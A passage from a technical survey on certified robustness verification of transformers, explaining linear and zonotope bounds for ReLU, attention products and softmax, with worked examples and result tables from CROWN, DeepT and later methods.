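A verifier can remedy this by keeping a formula for each value as well as a range. A linear bound is a linear function of earlier values that is always above, or always below, the value it bounds. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built a verifier called CROWN that uses these bounds.

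Suppose a ReLU's input $y$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If both ends are positive, the output is $y$, and if both are negative, it is 0, so no approximation is needed. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, CROWN encloses the bent function between two straight lines:

$$a\,y \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. Any slope $a$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN sets $a$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the curve.

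With $x$ between −1 and 3, this gives $x \le \text{ReLU}(x) \le 0.75x + 0.75$. Subtracting $x$ throughout shows that $f$ lies between 0 and $0.75 - 0.25x$, which is at most 1. The linear bounds recover the true range [0, 1] because the bounds on the ReLU are written in terms of the same $x$ that is subtracted.

A verifier can pass linear bounds through a network in two directions. In forward mode, it bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the network's input, then uses these to bound the next unit. In backward mode, it writes the output in terms of the units just before it, then in terms of the units before those, until only the input remains. At each nonlinear unit, it substitutes the unit's upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient.

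The two directions can give different answers even with one ReLU. Let $r = \text{ReLU}(x)$ as before, let the next layer compute $s = 2r$ and $p = r - x$, and let the output be $g = s - p$.

| Method | Bounds on $g$ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −4 to 9 |
| Linear bounds, forward | −3 to 6 |
| Linear bounds, backward | −2 to 6 |
| True range | −1 to 6 |

In forward mode, the lower bound on $g$ combines the lower bound on $s$ with the upper bound on $p$, as if the $r$ in each could take a different value. In backward mode, the verifier simplifies $2r - (r - x)$ to $r + x$ before replacing $r$ with a line. The remaining error comes from the line that bounds $r$ from below. If CROWN had used $r \ge 0$ instead of $r \ge x$, the lower bound on $g$ would have been exactly −1, but the lower bound on $f$ would have fallen to −3. The best slope therefore depends on how the rest of the network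 uses the unit.

Once the output's bounds are linear functions of the input, they are easy to turn into numbers. Under an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε, the minimum of a linear function is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. CROWN finds the largest radius it can certify by binary search, repeating the whole calculation for each ε. It can't reuse the lines from a previous ε, because the ranges that determine them change with ε.

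Backward mode also needs the input range of every ReLU before it can draw the lines, so CROWN does a backward pass for each layer in turn. For $m$ layers of $n$ units, the amount of computation grows as $m^2n^3$. CROWN is still far faster than an exact method. It took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units, while Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues, can take several hours for a network with 300 units. On fully connected image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger than those from a predecessor that required both lines to have the same slope.

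The method works for any activation function that fits between two lines, including smooth ones such as tanh and the sigmoid. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, a closely related verifier that combines linear constraints with intervals and also handles max-pooling. Attention requires multiplying two uncertain values, and neither method has a rule for this.

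### Two difficulties in attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for transformers. The classifiers label reviews as positive or negative. Each word enters as an embedding, a vector that plays the same role as an image token. Only the embeddings at one or two positions may change, by up to ε, and the verifier looks for a positive lower bound on the margin between the two classes.

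Attention is hard to bound partly because it multiplies and divides uncertain quantities by each other, while an ordinary layer only multiplies them by fixed weights. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks used gradient descent to search for linear bounds on such products. A transformer has far too many products for that (ViT-B/16 computes about 358 million products of query and key entries for a single photograph), so Shi and colleagues needed a formula that gives each bound directly.

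The other difficulty is that every output position depends on every input position, so a backward pass through an attention layer has to track all pairs of positions. This takes a lot of time and memory.

### Planes for a product

Consider a product $qk$, with $q$ between $l_q$ and $u_q$ and $k$ between $l_k$ and $u_k$. A short way to find a lower bound is to note that $q - l_q$ and $k - l_k$ are never negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying out $(q - l_q)(k - l_k) \ge 0$ gives

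$$qk \;\ge\; l_k\,q + l_q\,k - l_q l_k.$$

In the same way, $(q - l_q)(u_k - k) \ge 0$ gives

$$qk \;\le\; u_k\,q + l_q\,k - l_q u_k.$$

The right-hand sides are planes over the rectangle of possible $(q, k)$ pairs. Shi and colleagues derived the same planes in a longer way, by searching for those that leave the least volume between themselves and the surface $z = qk$, so the planes are optimal in that sense. The surface is a saddle, so a plane that is below it at the four corners of the rectangle is below it throughout the rectangle, and the same holds for a plane above it. This reduces the search to four inequalities, which they solved by hand.

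Suppose $q$ lies in [1, 2] and $k$ in [−1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives $qk$ the range [−2, 6]. The lower plane is $-q + k + 1$ and the upper plane is $3q + k - 3$.

| Corner $(q, k)$ | Lower plane | Product $qk$ | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Each plane touches the surface at three of the four corners. The upper plane is loosest at its fourth corner, (2, −1), where it exceeds the product by 4. The derivation shows that the gap at any point is exactly $(q - l_q)(u_k - k)$, so the largest gap is the width of one range times the width of the other, here 1 × 4.

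The lowest point of the lower plane is −2 and the highest point of the upper plane is 6, so the planes seem to give bounds no tighter than the interval. Sometimes their bounds are looser. If $q$ and $k$ both lie in [−2, −1], the interval for the product starts at 1, while the lower plane goes down to 0.

The planes pay off when $q$ and $k$ depend on the same input. Let $x$ be a value between −1 and 1, with $q = 1.5 + 0.5x$ and $k = 1 - 2x$, which gives the same two ranges as in the table. When $q$ is large, $k$ is now small, so the product can never reach 6. Substituting into the planes gives

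$$0.5 - 2.5x \;\le\; qk \;\le\; 2.5 - 0.5x,$$

and therefore a range of −2 to 3, which is exactly right.

A second pair of planes, which fits the opposite side of the saddle, leaves the same volume, and Shi and colleagues simply adopted the first pair. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that neither pair is always best and combine the two to get tighter bounds. Their baseline is still the 2020 method, which they describe as the state of the art.

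An attention score is a sum of such products, one for each pair of matching entries in the query and key. The verifier bounds the score by adding up the planes for these products, so their errors also accumulate.

### Softmax in pieces

Shi and colleagues tried to bound the division in softmax directly but found no simple formula, because the difference between the quotient and a plane can be smallest in the middle of the rectangle, where a check of the corners would miss it. They therefore replaced the division with a reciprocal followed by a product:

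| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of each score | A tangent to the curve | The line joining the ends of the curve |
| Sum of the exponentials | Sum of the lower bounds | Sum of the upper bounds |
| Reciprocal of the sum | Tangent at the midpoint | The line joining the ends |
| Exponential times reciprocal | Lower plane for a product | Upper plane for a product |
| Weight times value, summed over all positions | Sum of lower planes | Sum of upper planes |

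The verifier must keep the tangent to the exponential positive, because if the lower bound on the sum reached zero, the reciprocal could be infinitely large. The tangent at the point $d$ is $e^d(s - d + 1)$, which is positive at the low end $l$ of the score's range only if $d$ is less than $l + 1$. The verifier therefore sets $d$ to the midpoint of the range or $l + 0.99$, whichever is smaller.

This rule keeps the bounds finite, but they are still loose. For a score between −1 and 1, the tangent touches the exponential at −0.01. At a score of −1, the tangent is about 0.01, while the exponential is 0.37. When the lower bound on the sum of exponentials is too low, the upper bounds on its reciprocal and on the attention weights are too high.

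Splitting softmax into steps also loses the connection between them. If a row has only two scores, each between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic bounds the exponential and the sum separately, by [0.37, 2.72] and [0.74, 5.44], which gives an upper bound of 3.69 on the weight, although no softmax weight can exceed 1. Linear bounds keep part of the connection, since they bound both the exponential and the sum by functions of the same perturbed inputs. But nothing in the steps forces the weights in a row to sum to one.

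### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

With these pieces, a verifier could run entirely in backward mode, but it would need many coefficient matrices. If the transformer has $m$ sub-layers, counting each operation separately, and the sentence has $n$ positions, the backward pass needs a matrix for every pair of sub-layers and every pair of positions. The number of matrices therefore grows as $m^2n^2$, so doubling the sentence length quadruples it.

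Forward mode writes every bound directly in terms of the perturbed embeddings, so it needs only one set of coefficients for each sub-layer and position, or about $mn$ matrices. These matrices stay small if only one or two words can change. An ℓ∞ perturbation of an image changes every patch, so the matrices are larger and forward mode takes much more computation.

Shi and colleagues combined forward and backward bound propagation. Inside each attention layer, the verifier works forward from the queries, keys and values to the output, and stores the output's bounds as functions of the perturbed embeddings. In the rest of the network it works backward, but only to the nearest earlier attention layer, where it substitutes the stored bounds to express the result directly in terms of the perturbed embeddings. Every operation outside attention treats each position separately, so the backward passes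 no longer handle pairs of positions, and the number of matrices falls to about $m^2n$.

The table compares the three arrangements on reduced models with one perturbed word. It lists the average certified radius in the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm and the running time on one graphics card.

| Method | Yelp: radius | Yelp: time | SST: radius | SST: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
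| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The combined method loses almost nothing in precision and runs five to seven times as fast as backward mode alone.

### How much the verifier could prove

The main experiments used two collections of English text labelled as positive or negative. Yelp has 560,000 training reviews, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has about 67,000 training phrases and sentences. Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or three layers and four attention heads. They left out large pre-trained language models such as BERT, which they called "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies".

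For each model, they took ten correctly classified test sentences of up to 32 words and certified a radius for each word position, perturbing one at a time. They also tried every vocabulary word at each position to find the nearest one that changed the classification. The certified radius can't exceed the distance to that word. The table gives averages for the ℓ2 norm.

| Data and layers | Accuracy | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest flipping word | Linear bound as share of distance |
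|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.5% | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 91.5% | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 91.6% | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.2% | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 83.5% | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 layers | 83.9% | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

Even with one layer, linear bounds certify radii more than a thousand times larger than interval bounds do. The shares are lower in the ℓ∞ norm and fall from 27% to 3% on Yelp and from 32% to 13% on SST as the number of layers rises from one to three. Perturbing two words at once, in sentences of up to 16 words, reduced the ℓ2 radius for the three-layer models to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST.

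The last column probably makes the verifier look worse than it is. The vocabulary search considers only real words, but the certificate covers every point around the original embedding, including points that correspond to no word. One of those points may change the model's answer while being much closer to the original than the nearest word that does, so the true radius may be smaller than the distance in the table. The sample is also small, at ten sentences per model.

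Shi and colleagues also used word importance to check that the bounds reflect how the classifier behaves. A word that matters to the answer should have a small certified radius, because a small change to it could change the answer. They scored each word by how far its human rating in SST was from neutral. In 100 sentences, the words ranked least important using the bounds had an average score of 0.01, against 0.40 for those ranked least important using the gradient, which describes the network only very near the original sentence.

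### The change to layer normalization

These results depend on a change to the network's layer normalization. Standard layer normalization divides by a standard deviation, which the verifier has to compute from the entries' squared deviations from the mean. If a deviation could be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. With many such deviations, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small, and dividing by it gives a very large upper bound.

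Shi and colleagues removed only the division from the normalization, which makes it linear, so it needs no approximation. On Yelp, the average ℓ2 radius rose from 0.019 with standard normalization to 0.483 for one-layer models, and from 0.002 to 0.149 for two-layer models. Accuracy on Yelp fell slightly, from 91.7% to 91.5% with one layer and from 92.0% to 91.5% with two, while accuracy on SST rose slightly.

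The radii are not quite comparable, because the nearest word that flipped the prediction was about 15 units away in the standard one-layer model and only 1 unit away in the modified one. As a share of that distance, the radius grew even more, from about 0.1% to 48%. But the proofs hold only for the modified network, and the vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues keeps the division, applying it twice in every block.

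### Why depth hurts

On Yelp, the certified radius for a three-layer network was about a seventh of that for a one-layer network, while the distance to the nearest word that changed the prediction was roughly the same. The deeper network may be more fragile in ways the vocabulary search missed, but the way the bounds are calculated gives good reason to think that much of the drop comes from the verifier.

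Each approximation depends on the ranges produced by the previous one. For a product, the largest gap between the plane and the surface equals the width of one range times the width of the other, so doubling both ranges quadruples the gap. The wider output then enters the exponential, where it makes the line looser too. An attention layer multiplies uncertain quantities three times: queries by keys, then exponentials by reciprocals, then weights by values. The remaining error carries into the next layer.

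The direction of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are. Shi and colleagues tracked the difference between the coefficients of the upper and lower bounds in a plain feed-forward network. In forward mode, each layer multiplies this difference by the absolute values of its weights, so the contributions can only add up. In backward mode, the weights keep their signs, and positive and negative contributions partly cancel. This is the effect seen in the example with $g$, repeated at every layer. The combined method still runs forward inside attention, so it loses some of this cancellation there, but its radii in the comparison above were almost the same as those of backward mode.

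### From one architecture to any network

Shi and colleagues derived their bounds by hand for one architecture, as earlier researchers had done for recurrent and residual networks. Changing the architecture required new derivations and new code. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program each network's gradients themselves. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, computes linear bounds for general networks written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework.

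The library treats a network as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or an exponential. Each type of operation needs a rule for bounding its output, and the rule for multiplying two uncertain values comes from Shi and colleagues. A general procedure combines these rules. In backward mode, it processes a node only after every later node that uses its output, and adds up the coefficients from those later nodes. A residual connection, which sends the same token along two paths, therefore needs no special treatment.

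The procedure can run in several modes with very different costs. Take one ordinary pass through the network as the unit of cost:

- Interval bounds cost about as much as an ordinary pass.
- A backward pass from the output costs roughly one unit per class score, or about 1,000 units for an ImageNet classifier.
- Forward mode costs roughly one unit per perturbed input value. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,528 units.
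- Backward mode throughout costs one unit for every value that needs a bound. ViT-B/16 has millions of these.

Xu and colleagues therefore also provide hybrids, which use a method that needs little computation for the intermediate ranges and a backward pass only for the final output. They illustrate the differences on a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers. The computed output range is −56 to 32 with intervals, −56 to 24.3 with forward mode, and −42 to 24.3 with a backward pass that reuses the forward ranges. The true range, which can be worked out by hand for a network this small, is −33 to about 18.9, so even the tightest of the three is noticeably loose after two layers.

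They also tested a transformer on SST under a more realistic change, in which an attacker may replace up to six words with synonyms. The linear bounds stay the same, and only the last step changes. To find the worst combination of synonyms for a linear function, the verifier goes through the sentence word by word and records the lowest total for each number of replacements so far.

An ordinarily trained transformer classified 82.0% of test sentences correctly. With one replacement allowed, intervals certified 0.6% of sentences, forward mode certified 60.6%, and forward mode with a final backward pass certified 65.0%. With six replacements, the last method certified 38.7%. The same method certified no sentences for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

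Because the bounds are differentiable, Xu and colleagues could also train a transformer to tighten them. They combined interval bounds for the intermediate values with a backward pass for the output. Accuracy on unchanged sentences fell to 78.5%, but certified accuracy with six replacements rose to 77.4%. Training with interval bounds alone gave 76.6%, so the choice between interval and linear bounds made little difference once the network was trained for verification.

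## How have the bounds on attention been made tighter?

The 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues loses precision in attention mainly because it encloses each product of uncertain values between planes and replaces softmax with a chain of approximations. Most later work keeps the overall design but replaces either the planes or the softmax approximations. The exception is DeepT (2021), which uses a zonotope to describe all the values in a layer together instead of giving them separate upper and lower bounds.

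### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus a sum of noise terms:

$$v_i = c_i + g_{i1}e_1 + g_{i2}e_2 + \dots + g_{im}e_m, \qquad -1 \le e_j \le 1.$$

Each value has its own coefficients, but all the values share the unknowns $e_1, \dots, e_m$. The range of $v_i$ is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. A layer with fixed weights only multiplies and adds the coefficients, so it introduces no approximation error. When two values depend on the same unknown, their noise can cancel.

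Nonlinear functions need an approximation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), enclosed ReLU and other activation functions between two parallel lines. Take the earlier input $x$ between −1 and 3, which a zonotope writes as $1 + 2e_1$. The lines are $0.75x$ and $0.75x + 0.75$, so the output becomes $0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375e_2$, where the new unknown $e_2$ records the position between the lines. Subtracting $x$ gives

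$$\text{ReLU}(x) - x = 0.125 - 0.5e_1 + 0.375e_2,$$

which lies between −0.75 and 1. Intervals gave −3 to 4, and CROWN's linear bounds gave the true range of 0 to 1. The zonotope does worse than CROWN because its lower line must have the same slope as its upper line.

Products work in a similar way. In the earlier example, a query entry $q = 1.5 + 0.5e_1$ and a key entry $k = 1 - 2e_1$ depended on the same input. Multiplying them out gives

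$$qk = 1.5 - 2.5e_1 - e_1^2.$$

Every term except $-e_1^2$ fits the zonotope form exactly. Since $e_1^2$ lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace $-e_1^2$ with $-0.5 + 0.5e_2$, which gives $1 - 2.5e_1 + 0.5e_2$ and a range of −2 to 4. The planes of Shi and colleagues gave the exact range, −2 to 3. But the zonotope's upper and lower lines are only 1 apart everywhere, while those planes are 2 apart on average and 4 at worst. Which approximation is better depends on how later layers use the product.

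### DeepT

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, adapted zonotopes to attention. Their verifier, DeepT, uses a "multi-norm" zonotope with two groups of unknowns:

$$v = c + a \cdot \varphi + b \cdot e, \qquad \|\varphi\|_p \le 1, \quad -1 \le e_j \le 1.$$

The vector $\varphi$ represents the original perturbation, bounded in the attacker's norm, and the ordinary unknowns $e_j$ represent the approximation errors that accumulate. Suppose an attacker may move a word's 256-number embedding by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, and some value depends on all 256 numbers with the same weight $w$. The largest possible change in that value is $\sqrt{256}\,w\varepsilon = 16w\varepsilon$, and the multi-norm zonotope gives exactly this bound. A classical zonotope would have to enclose the ball of permitted embeddings in a box, giving a bound of $256w\varepsilon$.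 Under an ℓ∞ perturbation the permitted set is already a box, so the extra unknowns in $\varphi$ bring no benefit.

For the dot product of a query and a key, DeepT multiplies out the two expressions as above. It keeps the constant and linear terms, bounds the remaining terms, which contain products of two unknowns, and replaces them with one new noise term. A fast version bounds these products together using norms, while a slower, more precise version bounds pairs of unknowns separately.

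DeepT also rewrites softmax. Dividing the top and bottom of the usual fraction by $e^{s_i}$ gives the same attention weight in a different form:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\,s_j - s_i}}.$$

The verifier now subtracts the scores from each other before it approximates anything, so noise that shifts two scores equally cancels exactly. It also no longer has to multiply an exponential by a reciprocal. For two scores between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic on the original softmax formula gives an upper bound of 3.69 on a weight that can't exceed 0.88. On the new formula, it gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88.

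The weights in a row must still sum to one, and separate approximations of each weight do not guarantee this. DeepT adds it as a constraint. Suppose a row has two weights with the zonotope forms

$$w_1 = 0.5 + 0.38e_1 + 0.1e_2, \qquad w_2 = 0.5 - 0.38e_1 + 0.1e_3,$$

and the corresponding value entries are fixed at 10 and 11. The output $10w_1 + 11w_2$ is then $10.5 - 0.38e_1 + e_2 + 1.1e_3$, which ranges from 8.02 to 12.98. But a weighted average of 10 and 11 can never leave the interval between them. The weights sum to one only if $e_3 = -e_2$, and substituting this shrinks the last two terms to $-0.1e_2$. The range becomes 10.02 to 10.98.

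*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a general-purpose verifier that also adds linear constraints to zonotopes, such as requiring a ReLU's output to be at least as large as its input. In the ReLU example above, that constraint alone would raise the lower limit from −0.75 to the correct value of 0.

This precision takes memory because every nonlinear step adds noise terms, and any later value may need a coefficient for each. In a layer with four heads, a 32-word sentence has 4,096 attention scores, so the score calculation alone adds thousands of noise terms per layer. DeepT periodically merges the less important ones. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar operation, in which each value gets one error term of its own in place of many shared ones. If one value contains $0.01e_7 - 0.02e_8$, the merged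 term is $0.03e'$. The value's own range is unchanged, but its noise can no longer cancel against $e_7$ or $e_8$ in other values.

Bonaert and colleagues report that, on sentiment classifiers trained on SST and Yelp, DeepT can certify average radii 28 times larger than the state of the art. Their published code compares DeepT with the combined forward and backward method of Shi and colleagues. The fast version needs a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and the full set of experiments needs one with 24 gigabytes.

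*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is notably more efficient than the fully backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not certify more. This is compatible with DeepT's 28-fold gap over the combined method, because the baselines differ. The combined method was almost as precise as the backward one on the small models of 2020, so the gap probably comes from deeper networks, where the combined method's errors accumulate. If so, DeepT's advantage is that it avoids this loss of precision without the computation a full backward pass requires.

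DeepT could also certify sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Xu and colleagues had allowed at most six replacements in their synonym experiment. For the long sentences that DeepT certified, trying every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times longer than certifying them with DeepT.

### Softmax in one piece

DeepT still approximates the exponentials first and then the reciprocal. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds the whole softmax with curves and replaces them with straight lines only at the end.

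Their lower bound on the weight $w_1$ replaces each exponential in the denominator with its chord, the line that joins the two ends of the curve over the score's range. The chord is never below the exponential, so the fraction can only get smaller:

$$w_1 \;\ge\; \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j \text{chord}_j(s_j)}.$$

For the upper bound, they take the logarithm of the weight, $r = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j - s_1}$. This is a concave function of the scores (it bends downwards), so it needs no approximation. Only the last step, from $r$ back to $w_1 = e^r$, uses a chord. If $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$ are the smallest and largest values that the score ranges allow for the weight, then

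$$w_1 \;\le\; \underline{w} + (\overline{w} - \underline{w})\,\frac{r - \log \underline{w}}{\log \overline{w} - \log \underline{w}}.$$

These are called log-sum-exp bounds, after the function in $r$. Wei and colleagues also derived curved bounds from the older route through exponentials and a reciprocal. The log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the older route's. For the lower bound they could prove this only for two scores, for which they use a special formula:

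$$w_1 \;\ge\; \underline{w}^{\,(t-l)/(u-l)}\;\overline{w}^{\,(u-t)/(u-l)}, \qquad t = s_2 - s_1, \quad l \le t \le u.$$

The bounds are easy to compare when there are only two scores, because the first weight is then $w_1 = 1/(1 + e^t)$. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, $t$ lies between −2 and 2, and the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The table gives the values of each pair of bounds at three values of $t$.

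| Bounds on $w_1$ | $t = -1$ | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines at every step | 0.31 to 0.96 | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.10 to 0.87 |
| Curves, exponentials then reciprocal | 0.34 to 0.86 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.15 to 0.61 |
| Curves, log-sum-exp | 0.53 to 0.81 | 0.32 to 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.43 |
| True weight | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

At $t = 0$, the step-by-step upper bound of 0.91 is higher than the largest weight possible anywhere in the range, because a slightly loose bound on $e^t$ loosens the bound on the reciprocal. The tangent below $e^t$ must not become negative, so it touches the curve at −1 and reaches zero at −2. The lower bound on the denominator $1 + e^t$ is therefore 1, although the true minimum is 1.14. The reciprocal's chord then starts from a height of 1 instead of 0.88, so it is too high over most of the range.

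Verifiers such as CROWN can pass only linear bounds from layer to layer, so Wei and colleagues replace the curves with their tangents at the midpoint of the score ranges. The tangents are still valid bounds, because a tangent to a convex lower bound stays below it and a tangent to a concave upper bound stays above it. At $t = 0$ they give the same 0.32 to 0.67 as the curves. No single line can be tightest everywhere, and the tangents are looser away from the midpoint. At $t = -2$ the upper tangent gives 1.05, slightly worse than the step-by-step bound of 1.00.

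The new bounds gave only a small gain on sentences. Wei and colleagues tested a transformer with 74% accuracy on SST under ℓ∞ perturbations of the embeddings. The old and new bounds certified the same share of sentences at radii of 0.02 and 0.04. The new bounds raised the share from 45.0% to 47.2% at 0.1, and from 26.4% to 28.2% at 0.16. The gain was larger for image classifiers. The new bounds should take about as much computation as the old ones, since the verifier still propagates one line above and one below each weight. Keeping the curves and passing them to a general convex solver is slower, and took about five to eight times as long as using straight lines on ensembles of networks without attention.

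*GaLileo* (2024) also treats softmax as a single function of many scores, but bounds it directly with planes. On SST and Yelp, it certified radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues' combined method, in similar time.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest possible bounds when the verifier knows only a separate range for each score. A later layer usually needs a bound on a weighted sum of the attention weights, such as $10w_1 + 11w_2$. The paper proves that the minimum of such a sum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. The scores with the smallest coefficients are at their upper ends and the rest are at their lower ends, so after sorting a row of $K$ scores by coefficient, the verifier has only $K + 1$ candidates to check. With both scores between −1 and 1, the exact range of the example sum is 10.12 to 10.88.

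No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the separate ranges can give a tighter bound. On randomly generated rows of 128 scores, the average distance between the certified margin and the best attack fell from 0.68 with log-sum-exp bounds to 0.54, and the calculation took 0.08 seconds instead of 2. Neither method certified any case at that length. Further progress requires information about how the scores move together, which is lost when each score has a separate range but kept in a zonotope.

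*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) combines the two approaches. It applies the log-sum-exp form to a kind of zonotope that can also include squares and higher powers of the unknowns, so the softmax outputs remain linked. The paper states that the literature had no sound way to pass a whole set of scores through softmax, but DeepT seems to provide one.

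### Choosing the planes for each proof

The other source of error is the product of a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$. For $q$ in [1, 2] and $k$ in [−1, 3], Shi and colleagues bounded $qk$ from above with the plane $3q + k - 3$, which is exact at three corners and too high by 4 at (2, −1). A second upper plane, $-q + 2k + 2$, is exact at (2, −1) and too high by 4 at (1, 3).

| Corner $(q, k)$ | Product | $3q + k - 3$ | $-q + 2k + 2$ | Midway plane, $q + 1.5k - 0.5$ |
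|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| (2, −1) | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three planes are 1 above the product on average over the rectangle. Huang and colleagues observed that every mixture of the two original planes has this same average gap, so Shi and colleagues' criterion, the smallest average gap, can't be used to choose between them. They also argued that the criterion is wrong, because a robustness proof succeeds or fails on the gap at the input where the true margin is smallest, and nobody knows that input in advance. They therefore left the plane adjustable and let the proof attempt determine the setting.

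They built two adjustable families. One mixes the planes directly:

$$U_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)(3q + k - 3) + \alpha(-q + 2k + 2), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the 2020 plane, and setting it to 1/2 gives the midway plane, which a zonotope also produces when $q$ and $k$ share no noise terms. Each product has one such parameter for its upper plane and another for its lower plane. Huang and colleagues let the parameter run from −1 to 1, but the planes are the same.

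The other family starts from a curved bound. In the example it is

$$qk \;\le\; qk - 2(q - 1.5)^2 - 0.125(k - 1)^2 + 1,$$

which is exact at all four corners, 1 too high in the centre and 2/3 too high on average. The right-hand side is concave, so any tangent plane to it is a valid upper bound, and the adjustable parameters are the coordinates of the point where the plane touches.

The curve is tighter than any plane, but for every plane tangent to it, some mixture of the two original planes is at least as low over the whole rectangle. When a tangent plane is parallel to a mixture, the tangent plane is higher unless it touches the curve along the line where the curve's tangent is the midway plane.

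The verifier chooses the parameters by gradient descent. It computes the lower bound on the margin, differentiates it with respect to all the parameters at once, adjusts them and repeats. Every setting tried during the search gives a sound bound, so the proof is complete as soon as the bound becomes positive. Huang and colleagues start the mixtures close to the 2020 planes, so the search begins near the baseline's result.

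The tests covered both families on transformers with one to three layers, using 60 combinations of sentence and word position from Yelp and 50 from SST. The table gives average certified radii in the ℓ2 norm.

| Data and layers | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Mixed planes | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 5% |
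| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 9% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3% |

Mixing gave the best result in every row, as the comparison of the two families would suggest. The gains are modest and tend to grow with depth. In a separate test on three-layer networks, the ranges inside attention also shrank more in the later layers. For a three-layer network at one fixed radius, the new methods took up to 100 seconds, while the baseline took up to 21.

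### Two planes and a ReLU

Liu and colleagues derived the same mixed planes in a different way, in a tool called BuFFeT. Both upper planes are valid, so the lower of the two at each point is also valid. In the example, this minimum is exact at all four corners, and its largest error is 1 instead of 4. But it has a crease where the planes cross, and keeping both planes for each product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially through the network.

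Liu and colleagues wrote the minimum with a ReLU, a function for which verifiers already had a large stock of techniques:

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \text{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

If $U_1$ is the lower plane, the ReLU returns zero and $U_1$ remains. If $U_2$ is lower, the ReLU returns the difference, and subtracting it leaves $U_2$. To get a single plane that is safely above the minimum, the verifier needs only a line below the ReLU, and the usual choice is $\alpha$ times its input, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting that line gives

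$$U_1 - \alpha(U_1 - U_2) = (1 - \alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2,$$

which is exactly the mixture of Huang and colleagues. The relaxation gives back part of what the minimum gained, so everything depends on choosing $\alpha$ well.

BuFFeT has two ways of doing this. The rule-based version borrows DeepPoly's rule for ordinary ReLUs, which CROWN also uses: $\alpha$ is 1 if the input range $[l, u]$ reaches further above zero than below it, and 0 if the reverse holds. This picks one of the two original planes. In the example the ReLU's input is

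$$U_1 - U_2 = 4q - k - 5,$$

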